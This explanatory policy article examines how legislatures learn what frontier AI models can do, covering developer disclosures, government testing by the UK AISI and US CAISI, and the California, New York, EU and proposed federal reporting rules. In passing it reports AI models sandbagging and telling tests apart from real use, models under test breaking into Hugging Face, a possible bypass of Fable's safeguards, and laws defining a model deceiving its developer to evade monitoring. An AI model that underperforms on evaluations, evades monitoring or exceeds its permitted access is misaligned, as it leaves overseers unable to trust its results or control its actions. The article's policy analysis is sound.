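# How legislatures learn what AI systems can do when the facts come from the developers

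## What legislatures need to know about AI systems, and who holds the facts

A legislature that writes rules for advanced artificial intelligence (AI) needs to know what the most capable systems can do, and most of what it knows comes from the companies that build them. A few firms, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, train general-purpose AI models, which write text and computer code and increasingly carry out long tasks on their own. Laws call these companies frontier developers and define them by the computing power they use in training and often by their revenue. Legislators worry most about dangerous capabilities, which could contribute to mass harm, such as helping people make weapons or hacking without human direction. The choice between requiring tests before release, limiting who may use a model and leaving the industry alone depends a good deal on which models have these capabilities.

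The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the science with advisers from more than 30 countries and international organisations, describes an information asymmetry between developers and everyone else. Developers know what data they trained a model on, what safety problems came up during development and how the model performed on internal tests, and much of this never leaves the company. The best models also improve from month to month, while a major law takes years to draft and negotiate. Bengio and colleagues call the result an "evidence dilemma", in which a legislature that acts early may entrench rules that do not work, and one that waits for firm evidence may leave the public exposed.

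### Can this model break into a bank?

In 2026, Representative Andrew Garbarino, who chairs the US House Homeland Security Committee, attended a closed-door demonstration of Anthropic's Mythos model. Anthropic told the model to find a flaw in a banking system and withdraw money from accounts, according to The News International's *'It's scary': US congressman reacts to Anthropic's powerful AI model* (2026). The model did so, then found and repaired the same flaw. "I say act, but I don't know what the answer is," Garbarino said afterwards.

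The demonstration shows that Mythos can exploit a flaw in at least one banking system. A legislator would still want to know the conditions, all of which Anthropic set: whether the system was a live bank's or a replica, whether the model started inside or outside the network, whether anybody was defending the system, and how many earlier attempts had failed.

A British government test comes closer to an answer. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports how the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the version of Mythos that Anthropic announced in April 2026. AISI began with "capture the flag" exercises, in which a model must exploit a weakness in a target system to retrieve a hidden piece of text. Mythos Preview succeeded on 73% of the expert-level exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025. Each exercise tests one skill, but a real break-in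 takes dozens of steps in sequence, so AISI built a simulated company network called "The Last Ones". Taking it over requires 32 steps, starting with scouting the network, and AISI estimated that a human would need 20 hours. Mythos Preview took over the whole network in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model.

AISI's staff had told the model to attack and given it access to the network. The network had no active defenders, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. AISI therefore concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended business systems once it had network access, but said it could not be sure about well-defended ones. To find out whether the model could attack a bank, which should be well defended, testers would have to run it many times against a replica with monitoring switched on and a security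 team at work. AISI plans to build test networks with these defences.

### What a test result can establish

AISI's exercises are capability evaluations, which test what a model can do rather than what it usually does. Directing the model to take over a network is such a test, whereas counting the harmful replies in ten thousand ordinary conversations measures its usual behavior.

A test's result depends heavily on elicitation, the effort and tools that a tester uses to bring out a model's full ability. Elicitation includes the wording of the instructions, the software through which the model acts, any extra training, and the amount of computing the tester pays for. In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, AISI explains that it allows each model only 2.5 million tokens (the word fragments in which models read and write) per task on its standard set of hacking tasks, so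 that it can compare models over time. AISI acknowledges that this cap and a simple software set-up understate what the newest models can do. On its simulated networks, it allows 100 million tokens and expects that scores would rise further with more.

A careful statement of a test result includes the conditions of the test. In AISI's set-up, with 2.5 million tokens per task, Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80% of the time at hacking tasks that take a human expert 16 minutes, provided the tasks resemble those in AISI's set. Without those qualifiers, the statement becomes "the model can do 16 minutes of hacking", which nobody tested. *Frontier Lag* (2026), a study of how academic papers report AI abilities, argues that without an account of the elicitation, a capability claim is "really just a claim about a testing configuration". It also cites work by METR, a nonprofit that tests models,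 in which changing the elicitation moved scores on some tasks much more than changing the model version did.

A success on a capability test is stronger evidence than a failure. A model that takes over a network has the ability to do so, at least under those conditions. If it fails, it may still have the ability, because the tester may not have drawn it out or may have picked a task that blocked the model for an irrelevant reason. Mythos Preview at first could not finish "Cooling Tower", a simulated attack on industrial control equipment. AISI warned against reading much into that, because the model had got stuck in the ordinary office-computing part of the exercise. A later version of the same model completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts, and The Last Ones in 6 of 10. An official who had told a committee that Mythos could not complete Cooling Tower would have needed to correct the record,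 even though no new product had gone on sale.

A test can also miss a capability by chance. Suppose a model can break into a given system on one attempt in ten, with each attempt independent. It will fail ten times in a row with probability 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. A tester who sees ten failures can rule out only success rates above roughly 26%, at the usual 95% confidence. A criminal who made a hundred attempts with the same model would almost certainly get in.

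Models can also underperform on tests, which researchers call sandbagging and have observed in experiments. Bengio and colleagues add that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, and warn that finding no risk in a test does not mean the risk is low. Developers accept the principle, and one promises in its safety framework (a developer's published rules for assessing and limiting severe risks) to use elicitation techniques that "avoid underestimating model capabilities". *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave that developer half marks on this point because it offered no evidence that its efforts would match those of a determined attacker.

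### With safeguards and without

A legislator who asks about "the model" may mean a version with safeguards or one without. Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025), in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, define a pre-mitigation model as one with no safeguards, so that it refuses nothing, and a post-mitigation model as one to which the developer has added protections such as trained refusals and filters. Two available versions may also differ only in how many safeguards they have. Anthropic's Fable, released widely in June 2026, is Mythos with additional safeguards to restrain its hacking abilities. According to Rep. Liccardo's office, Amazon's researchers then found a possible way around those safeguards and alerted the government.

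Testing a model without its safeguards approximates the worst that a thief or skilled attacker could get out of it. Testing it with safeguards shows how well they hold against the methods the testers tried. Because attackers keep inventing new methods, Bowen and colleagues regard these results as a lower bound on possible harm.

Neither result is enough on its own. A committee might hear only that a model refused every request to attack a bank. The model may be incapable of the attack, in which case even publishing it for anyone to download could be reasonable. Or it may be capable but trained to decline, in which case Bowen and colleagues would allow, at most, access through a monitored service, with strong protection against theft of the model. The two cases call for very different laws, but the refusals look the same in both. Conversely, a model that agrees to help with an attack may be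 harmless because its help is no good.

### What outsiders can find out alone

Anybody with an account can test a released model, and AISI, academics and rival companies all do. Outsiders can go further with open-weight models, which anyone can download. They can remove the safeguards through further training and measure what the model can do once they are gone, all without asking the developer. Outsiders also see some real-world effects, as when a bank discovers that somebody has exploited a flaw.

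Outsiders can see other evidence only if the company shares it, including the version of a model without safeguards. Developers often add refusals in the same round of training that makes a model useful, so no earlier, unguarded copy may exist, and the developer has to build a "helpful-only" model for testing. Outsiders also lack access to unreleased models, some of which are more capable than anything on sale, and to incident logs. A company may not have read its own logs. According to a congressional follow-up letter that Rep. Casar's office published, the earliest of Anthropic's 2026 hacking incidents went undetected for about three months, before the company began reviewing its test transcripts. Tests that a developer started and abandoned are the hardest to see from outside, since they may leave no document to request.

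Outsiders cannot fill these gaps by building a comparable model, because training one costs hundreds of millions of dollars. They depend instead on developers agreeing to give them access. AISI could test the later version of Mythos Preview because it received access. The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, did not receive that access.

### Self-report and selective disclosure

In April 2026 the Federal Reserve and the Treasury called in the heads of the largest American banks and warned them that Anthropic's Mythos model threatened their security. ChinaTechNews' *The Fed rang the alarm about Anthropic's Mythos AI* (2026), a republished CNBC article, reported that the Fed lacked access to the model for at least three months. Its staff could not have checked the warning by running Mythos, so they had to rely on Anthropic or somebody else in government.

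Information of this kind is a self-report when it comes from the system's developer and the recipient has not checked it, even if a government agency passes it on. If a company measures a success rate and tells an agency, which then tells a committee, the committee has heard from two sources but has only one measurement. It is therefore useful to ask officials who ran the model. The National Security Agency (NSA), which did have access to Mythos, could have given a different answer from the Fed.

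A self-report can be true and still mislead. Selective disclosure means giving true information while leaving out, delaying or blurring what is unfavourable. Suppose a developer's own staff set a new model on a replica of a bank's network ten times, with its safeguards off, and it took over the network three times. To publish "no takeovers" for that test would be a lie. The developer has other ways to keep the result from a legislator:

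- Omission: it publishes a second test, with safeguards on, in which the model refused to try, and leaves out the first.
- Delay: it publishes both results, some months after the release or the committee's vote.
- Vague wording: it reports "some improvement on cybersecurity tasks". Meta came close to this with its Llama 3.1 model in 2024. As Bowen and colleagues found, its public account of tests for help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons was one sentence, which reported no "meaningful uplift" for malicious actors and did not specify whether the safeguards were on.
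- Choice of test: it reports results from a quiz about network security, or from runs with a small token budget, where the model looks weak.
- Not testing: it never builds the replica, and states truthfully that it has no evidence the model can attack a bank.

A developer that doesn't test its system only loosely counts as withholding information, since it has no finding to hold back, but legislators end up just as uninformed. A ban on false statements would prohibit lying but not withholding findings or failing to test.

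A company may leave information out of its account in good faith. Details of a successful attack can help the next attacker, and engineers drop tests because the software broke. Selective reporting also doesn't always make a model look safer, since a company that sells both a powerful model and protection from it has reasons to impress a committee as well as to reassure it. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) describes sceptics who thought Anthropic had exaggerated, some of whom pointed out that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of hacking tests. Finley's Associated Press article *Anthropic's Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (2026) reports that more than 100 cybersecurity experts and executives told the government in June that the Mythos models were "quite good" at finding and exploiting flaws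 but "not uniquely good at these tasks".

### From the laboratory to the legislator

News of the three takeovers in ten attempts could reach a legislature by several routes, and on each it would pass through other people first.

The developer's own report is the most direct source. Engineers run the tests, and a manager decides whether they count as a finished evaluation or a trial run. Whoever writes the system card, which the developer publishes with a model to describe its tests and safeguards, chooses whether to include the result and whether to report it as a number or describe it in words. Lawyers may edit the sentence, and a committee aide then has to find it.

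Companies also brief legislators in person. Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic meet with House committee over advanced cyber models* (2026) describes an April briefing for Homeland Security Committee staff, and in May Anthropic gave the committee a live demonstration of Mythos. The committee's senior Democrat and the Republican chair of its cybersecurity panel both missed the demonstration, and staff were to brief another member, according to CyberScoop's *Closed briefing sets stage for House hearing on Anthropic’s Mythos*. Those who attended emphasized different points. An aide told GovExec that the demonstration showed how urgently federal agencies needed access to such models (*House Homeland panel gets a rare look at advanced AI tool*, 2026). A second source told CyberScoop that members of both parties focused on America's lead in computing power.

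An agency briefing also depends on the agency's staff, who choose what to test or merely pass on what the company told them, and on secrecy rules, which may keep the details from most members. Legislators then repeat what they heard in their own words. At a Senate hearing in June, Senator Mark Warner said that Mythos "broke into almost all of our classified systems" within hours, and credited the information to General Joshua Rudd, who heads the NSA. An unnamed official told Finley that the model had identified certain vulnerabilities within hours in a joint test with intelligence agencies, but that this did not mean it could exploit them in that time. The NSA declined to comment. The public cannot tell whether the stronger claim began with Rudd or with Warner, or whether it was accurate. A legislator would need to know whether the model could exploit the vulnerabilities or only find them.

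An outside audit can reveal a fact only if that fact falls within the agreed scope. Unless a law specifies which version of the model to hand over, the developer chooses, and Bowen and colleagues found in early 2025 that outside evaluators mostly worked on versions with the safeguards on. An auditor testing such a version would never see the three takeovers. An auditor that did see them might still have to negotiate the wording of its published findings with the client.

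Research services are further removed from the facts. The Congressional Research Service and the Government Accountability Office advise the US Congress, and an analyst there who relies on system cards will have the same gaps in their information as the cards do, though a good analyst will notice when one developer gives a figure for something that a rival describes only with an adjective. Summaries lose further detail. The Office of Technology Assessment, which Congress created in 1972 and abolished in the 1990s, sent full reports to the committees that had asked for them and offered summaries to everyone else. In Transformer's *How to fill Congress’s AI knowledge gap*, Kevin Kosar of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, describes the value of a broker who helps legislators "understand what they're not being told".

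At a hearing, the chair picks the date and the witnesses, the company prepares its executive, and the executive answers the question as the member put it. A member who has never heard of the ten attempts will not ask about them, and Garbarino estimated that 95% of his colleagues did not understand what was going on in AI. Interest in this route is still growing. CyberScoop's *House Dems foreshadow an aggressive tone on AI, regulation* (2026) reported that in December 2026 House Democrats signalled plans to investigate AI firms, while Republicans complained that federal agencies were not enforcing existing laws.

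People who study or practise AI policy disagree about which of these routes a legislature should trust most. Some would keep developers as the main source, since they see the test results first, and punish them for false or missing reports. Others want government testers to run the models themselves and brief legislators on what they find. Advocates of outside audits would give the job to independent specialists with guaranteed access to the companies' systems and records. Supporters of the former Office of Technology Assessment want the legislature to hire technical experts who answer to it alone. Some members of Congress would rather question company executives directly as witnesses.

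## The case for developers' own reports, backed by penalties

Of the five views, legislators have acted most on the one that relies on developers' own reports. California has had such a law, SB 53, since January 2026. New York's version, the *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (New York State Senate, 2026), takes effect on 1 January 2027.

California's law, SB 53, grew out of Governor Gavin Newsom's 2024 veto of SB 1047, a stricter bill that included a "kill switch" for dangerous models. Newsom also commissioned a group of experts to advise on what to do instead. Their *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (June 2025) treated transparency as the key to better research on the safety of frontier models, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, by the think tank CSIS. The group also recommended outside testing and protection for whistleblowers, so legislators would not have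 to rely on companies' word alone. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) reports that SB 53 adopts key elements of the group's report.

Supporters point out that developers know the most about what their systems can do. The engineer who watched a model take over the replica bank network could report it the same day, whereas a government would first have to obtain the model without its safeguards and set up a test. In the opening findings of *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), the California Legislature describes disclosure as a way to "leverage industry expertise".

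Once a company publishes its report, other people can contradict it. Academics and rival engineers can run a released model on the same tasks, and a former employee may notice that a test is missing. The major companies were already publishing safety frameworks voluntarily, but the California Legislature found that "not all developers are providing reporting that is consistent and sufficient". If every developer has to cover the same topics, a gap in one company's report is easier to see.

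A penalty raises the cost of a false or shaded account. Without a reporting law, a company that ignores its own safety framework has mostly just broken a promise. Under SB 53 a large developer that does so has broken the law, because it must comply with whatever framework it publishes. (This also gives the company a reason to promise little.)

The companies' own support is part of the case. While state legislators were debating disclosure rules, Anthropic proposed its own as a model for state, federal or international law. OpenAI's policy blueprint, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, describes the California, New York and Illinois laws as "a meaningful consensus" that Congress should now adopt. OpenAI calls this route "reverse federalism", and it would presumably also rather follow one federal rule than several state ones. The California Legislature's analysis of SB 53, *Artificial intelligence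 models* (2025), lists three advocacy groups behind the bill: Economic Security California Action, Encode and the Secure AI Project. CSIS found that the strictest state bills had failed while modest ones that mirrored industry practice had become law. Advocates of tougher rules can fairly reply that legislators won industry's consent by settling for weaker rules.

### What California requires

SB 53 covers any company that has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including those used for later fine-tuning. A company that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year is a "large" frontier developer and has further duties.

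Outsiders cannot easily tell which companies these are, because only the developers know the true operation counts for their models. As of May 2026, Epoch AI's estimates put only three models above 10²⁶ operations, according to CSIS: xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4, and OpenAI's GPT-4.5.

Most of the duties concern "catastrophic risk". SB 53 defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have done one of the following:

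- given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carried out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight
- evaded the control of its developer or user

A large developer must publish a safety framework describing how it sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities, assesses models against them, applies safeguards, secures unreleased models against theft and responds to incidents. It must review the framework every year and, if it makes a material change, publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

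When a large developer releases a new or substantially modified model, it must also publish a transparency report, which may be part of the system card. The report summarises the company's assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and how far outside evaluators were involved. Smaller frontier developers need to publish only basic facts, such as the release date, the languages the model supports and its intended uses.

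Suppose a large developer releases the model that took over the replica bank network. If the company ran that test as an assessment under its framework, it must summarise the test and the result, though the summary need not include the figure of three in ten. If some engineers ran it on their own initiative, or if the company judges that such an attack could not do $1 billion of damage, it need not mention the test. A summary that implied the model was harmless could break SB 53's ban on materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the statement was made in good faith and was reasonable in the circumstances.

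The company may redact what it publishes where necessary to protect trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the original for five years. It does not have to send the state an unredacted copy.

Developers give the state other information in confidence. Large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal deployment, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. All frontier developers must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. A report to the Office need only include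 the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short plain description, and whether the incident involved internal use.

SB 53 defines an incident narrowly. Theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and loss of control over a model count only if they result in death or bodily injury. The other two kinds of incident are harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised, and a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to provoke it does not count. SB 53 would therefore not require a company to report that a foreign intelligence service had copied its best model, as long as nobody had yet been hurt.

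The attorney general can sue a large developer for up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. That maximum is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company just over the $500 million threshold, and 0.01% for one with revenue of $10 billion. A fine deters a false statement only if the company expects to lose more from the fine than it gains from the falsehood. If the attorney general has a one in four chance of discovering a violation and winning the case, the expected fine is at most $250,000. Smaller frontier developers must also report, but the penalty clause applies only to large ones.

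Liability is another possible sanction besides fines. In *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a critique of OpenAI's blueprint, the Institute for Security and Technology argues that liability for severe harms is what would give a developer's other duties consequences. It adds that the blueprint offers liability only as a single principle, leaving legislators to turn it into a workable standard.

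SB 53 also makes it more likely that an employee will expose a false report. A company may not silence or punish employees responsible for managing the risk of critical incidents if they tell the attorney general or a federal authority, with reasonable cause, that the company has broken the law or created a specific and substantial danger.

### New York and the European Union

The New York State Legislature's *A. 9449*, which rewrote the RAISE Act before it took effect, follows California's law closely, with the same computing and revenue thresholds, grounds for redaction and narrow definition of an incident. Its reporting deadline is shorter, at 72 hours after the company determines that an incident has occurred or learns enough to reasonably believe so. A large developer can send its internal-use summaries less often than every three months only if the office that receives them, part of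 the state's Department of Financial Services, agrees.

New York's amended RAISE Act allows fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The original act allowed up to $10 million and $30 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. Legislators also dropped the original's whistleblower protections, a decision CSIS calls a missed opportunity.

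The European Union's AI Act sets a lower threshold of 10²⁵ operations for its heaviest duties on general-purpose models, and the European AI Office can designate smaller models that pose a systemic risk. CSIS counts about fifteen models between the European and American thresholds. The Act describes the duties broadly, and a voluntary Code of Practice fills in the details for companies that sign it. Signatories assess and reduce risks, publish a safety framework (often in redacted or summarised form) and report serious incidents to the AI Office.

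Their deadlines depend on the harm:

| Harm | Deadline under the EU Code |
|---|---|
| Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

Under the EU's rules, a theft of model weights that injured nobody could count as a serious cybersecurity breach. The AI Act allows the European Commission to fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is greater. For a company with revenue of $10 billion, 3% is $300 million, a hundred times New York's maximum for a repeat violation.

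### The federal bills

Congress has passed no equivalent law. On 23 July 2026 Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) with cosponsors from both parties. He said it would "provide developers with clear rules of the road", according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

The bill was referred to two House committees that same day, the last action listed in LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). In August Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, pressed for a committee vote in September and for new language on containing models (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*). House committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this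 Summer*). The current Congress ends in early January 2027, and sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill it has not passed by then.

Section 4 of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would require every developer that passes 10²⁶ operations to report on its models and incidents, whatever its revenue. Those with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years would also have to publish a safety framework, undergo yearly outside audits and submit summaries of the risks from internal use. A company that spends heavily but sells little would therefore avoid the fuller duties in California and New York but not those in the federal bill.

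Under the FRONTIER Act, as in the states, a developer would publish a report when it releases a new or substantially modified model. California asks for summaries of the risk assessments, but the Act asks for information on "each assessment" under the company's framework, along with the results, in a machine-readable format. This would make it harder to publish a favourable test and leave out an unfavourable one, unless the company never treated the unfavourable test as part of its framework. A developer could postpone publication if it released a model under confidentiality obligations for security reasons, provided it sent the report to the government by the time of release.

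The bill would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security to receive the confidential reports, according to *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026). Developers would have 72 hours to report an incident once they had facts supporting a reasonable belief that one had occurred, and 24 hours to alert law enforcement to an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Theft of model weights and loss of control would count as incidents even if no one was hurt. Developers would also submit summaries of risks from internal use every three months, unless the Under Secretary agreed to another schedule.

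The redaction rules are looser than California's in that companies could remove details of their "risk-prevention mechanisms", a phrase they could interpret broadly, as well as trade secrets and security information. The rules are stricter in that companies would have to send the Under Secretary an unredacted copy, so at least one official could see the redacted material.

The bill also prohibits a developer from knowingly making an inaccurate statement or conveying a false impression, which could cover a misleading report even if every sentence in it were true. But the prohibition applies only to the report that accompanies a release, not to the safety framework, incident reports, summaries of internal use, speeches or briefings to committees. California and New York ban misleading statements about catastrophic risk wherever a developer makes them. A federal statute already makes it a crime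 to lie to a federal agency, which should deter outright falsehoods in the confidential reports. It is less clear what would deter a misleading safety framework.

The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, and each day of a continuing violation counts separately. A developer that publishes a report 30 days late could therefore be fined up to $30 million. Unlike the state penalties, these fines would apply to every frontier developer.

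In November 2026 Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy (two Democrats and a Republican) released an outline of another bill, the SAFE AI Act. According to CyberScoop, it would require companies to publish and enforce safety frameworks, with civil penalties for violations, and to set up channels for working with government and outside researchers. Companies would also have to disclose their practices for autonomous research and development, in which AI systems do the work of building AI. Neither state law specifically requires that disclosure.

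### What reaches legislators

Legislators can read the published frameworks and transparency reports. The confidential reports go to an executive agency, which passes on much less than it receives.

| | Regular report to legislators | First due | Individual incident reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | Incidents, aggregated and anonymised | 1 January 2027 | The state may send them to the Legislature |
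| New York | Incidents, aggregated and anonymised, plus recommended changes to the law and other relevant information | 1 January 2028 | The office may send them to "other governmental entities" |
| FRONTIER Act (proposed) | Incidents, aggregated and anonymised | 1 January 2028 | Section 4 provides no route to Congress |

All three leave out information that would compromise trade secrets, developers' cybersecurity, public safety or national security. California's report is due first, and the California Office of Emergency Services' *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, an official schedule, lists the Legislature as the report's recipient. The report may contain little, since few events meet the definition. Because there are only a handful of frontier developers, an agency may also have to describe an event vaguely to avoid revealing which company was involved.

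California's Legislature will receive two other yearly documents. The attorney general must send it an anonymised report on whistleblower disclosures, and the Department of Technology must advise it on updating the definitions that determine which companies and models the law covers. New York's report goes to the governor and eight legislators: the majority and minority leaders of both chambers, and the chair and senior minority member of one technology committee in each. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) confirms that the state office can choose to pass individual incident reports to other government bodies. The act calls these bodies "governmental entities" but does not define the term, so a committee that wanted an incident report might have to argue that the term includes the legislature.

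In the European Union, developers of general-purpose models report incidents to the AI Office, which is part of the European Commission. The AI Act requires the Commission to send the European Parliament a review of the whole law every four years, starting in 2029, but does not require a yearly account of those incidents.

The three takeovers of the bank network would not appear in these incident reports, because a successful test harms nobody and is not an incident. If the company never released the model, it would have no transparency report to publish either. The result might appear in a quarterly summary to the Office of Emergency Services, but SB 53 requires the Office to restrict those summaries to staff who need to know, and does not list them among the documents the Office may forward to legislators. New York's office, however, is allowed to share its summaries with other government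 bodies.

The FRONTIER Act could also reduce what state legislators receive, because it would override state rules on transparency, audits and incident reporting. If developers then stopped filing with California, the state would have little left to aggregate. Section 4 would give federal incident reports to state attorneys general who asked for them, but not to state legislatures.

### Who decides what to report

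Critics object that the developer makes nearly every judgement that determines what others learn. It writes its own risk thresholds and decides which tests belong to its framework, when a modified model needs a new report, what to redact, and whether an event was an incident. It could therefore comply fully with a framework that asks little of it. According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, SB 53 sets no particular standards for disclosures and only requires developers to explain "whether and how" they manage catastrophic risks.

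In 2026, AI models undergoing tests hacked into Hugging Face, an online repository of AI software. Whether the reporting rules cover such a break-in depends heavily on definitions. If nobody was injured, the loss-of-control clause in the California and New York laws would not apply. Under the FRONTIER Act, the developer would have to decide whether it had lost control of its model, a phrase the bill does not define. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a nonprofit, told a House hearing in December that the incident and others like it "trace back to human decisions" about how to set up and supervise the tests, as CyberScoop reported. Chilson was arguing that existing law can hold companies responsible, but a company's lawyers could use the same point to argue that nobody had lost control. The deadlines also depend on the developer, because they run only from when it discovers an incident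 or has reason to believe one has occurred. For the Anthropic incident that went unnoticed for about three months, a 72-hour deadline would have made no difference until somebody read the logs.

Supporters reply that a legislature can start with a modest law and tighten it. The California Legislature wrote that legislation needs to "track the frontier" of AI research, and the Department of Technology's yearly advice gives it a regular chance to do so. There is some evidence of such tightening. New York set a 72-hour deadline, where California had allowed 15 days. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* noted that the discussion draft behind the FRONTIER Act had already changed the states' definition of an incident, and the bill itself drops the requirement that somebody be hurt. The bill also directs the Under Secretary to set minimum requirements for safety frameworks, so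 companies would do less of the drafting themselves.

Revision can also weaken a law. New York cut its fines by nine-tenths before they had applied to anyone. The FRONTIER Act would allow the Under Secretary to raise the computing and revenue thresholds by regulation, exempting more companies, but not to lower them. California's Department of Technology advises only on who is covered, not on the definition of an incident. Legislators can also be slow. At the December hearing, Representative Eric Burlison, a Missouri Republican, estimated that Congress takes two or three years to produce a regulation.

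The reply also depends on legislators hearing about the events their definitions miss. They cannot learn of these events from the reports, because a company has no duty to report an event outside the definition. Congress learned of the Hugging Face break-in because Hugging Face, the victim, disclosed it, five days before the developer gave its own account.

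## The case for government testers who brief the legislature

If developers decide which of their own tests count, a legislature can ask someone else to run the tests. Supporters of government testing would have public officials test the models themselves and report what they find.

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group in Washington, published a detailed version of this view in August 2026. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* proposes that the federal government examine every company that has trained a model with at least 10²⁶ operations and spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. Government staff would test the models, including those a company uses only internally. A separate team, modelled on the supervisors the Federal Reserve assigns to the largest banks, would inspect the company's safety practices.

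ARI wants both testing and inspection because they catch different failures. Testing can reveal that a model passed a danger threshold and the company did nothing about it, while inspection can reveal that the company never ran a test. If a developer avoided building a replica bank network so that it would have nothing to report, it would have to explain that to the inspectors.

Much of the case is about motive. A company that reports three takeovers in ten attempts may have to delay a release or lose customers, whereas a civil servant who reports the same figure does not face those risks. ARI would also rotate the examiners and restrict their moves to and from the companies they examine. Private auditors could share the work later, but the government would always conduct some examinations itself to check the auditors' work.

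Some supporters add that only the state has the knowledge to run certain tests. To judge whether a model's answer would help somebody build a nuclear weapon, a tester has to know how the weapon works. US law keeps that secret, so a developer's staff cannot lawfully check the answer. Since 2024 Anthropic has therefore let the National Nuclear Security Administration, which looks after the American nuclear stockpile, test its models. The same argument applies less strongly to hacking. The NSA could try Mythos on classified systems, while Anthropic would have needed an invitation to do so.

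### How the testers get access

The main American tester is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, in the Commerce Department. The Biden administration founded it as the AI Safety Institute. The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025 and, by October 2026, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

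CAISI gets models through voluntary agreements with the companies. OpenAI and Anthropic signed in 2024. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI followed in May 2026, by which time the two older agreements had been renegotiated, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*. CAISI can test models before and after release and do related research with the companies. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* adds that nobody in the federal government or at the companies has a legal duty to listen to what CAISI finds.

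The United States came close to a compulsory system. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets the president demand information from industry. The order required companies training models with more than 10²⁶ operations to tell the government about the training, how they protected the model's weights and the results of their safety tests. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule that would have made these reports quarterly. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day in office, before the rule was final. Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026) pointed out that many of the ideas his own officials discussed in spring 2026 had already been in Biden's order.

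Britain's AISI also depends on the companies' consent. Several promised access at the AI summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. In May 2024, the House of Commons science committee said it was concerned by reports that AISI had been unable to test some models before release, and asked the government to name any developer that refused. Access has improved since then. According to Transformer, the system cards for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and for Anthropic's Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities that AISI found, and none that CAISI found.

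Funding probably explains part of the difference. Transformer reports that AISI has almost six times CAISI's funding and more than three times its staff. An Associated Press story published by ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), puts CAISI's budget at about an eighth of AISI's. The two figures are roughly consistent, because the Associated Press counts only CAISI's regular $10 million a year, while Transformer adds $5 million a year from a government loan. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI told Transformer that the United States would benefit from being able to do the same work as AISI.

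Neither institute needs permission to test open-weight models. UK AISI has published results for two Chinese ones, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro.

### A joint test of Kimi K3

A joint test by the two institutes in July 2026 gives a fair idea of what legislators could expect from government testers. Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, released its Kimi K3 model on 16 July and planned to let anyone download it by 27 July. The institutes published their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) on 23 July, while the model was still available only through hosted services.

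One of their two tests, Carnegie Mellon University's ExploitBench, uses 41 recent flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs web pages' code. It measures how far a model gets in turning each flaw into a working attack. Kimi K3 scored 32%, against 24% for GLM-5.2, which had been the strongest downloadable model at hacking in June. Kimi K3 never achieved arbitrary code execution, the most serious outcome, which lets an attacker hijack the target. The most capable models achieved it on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

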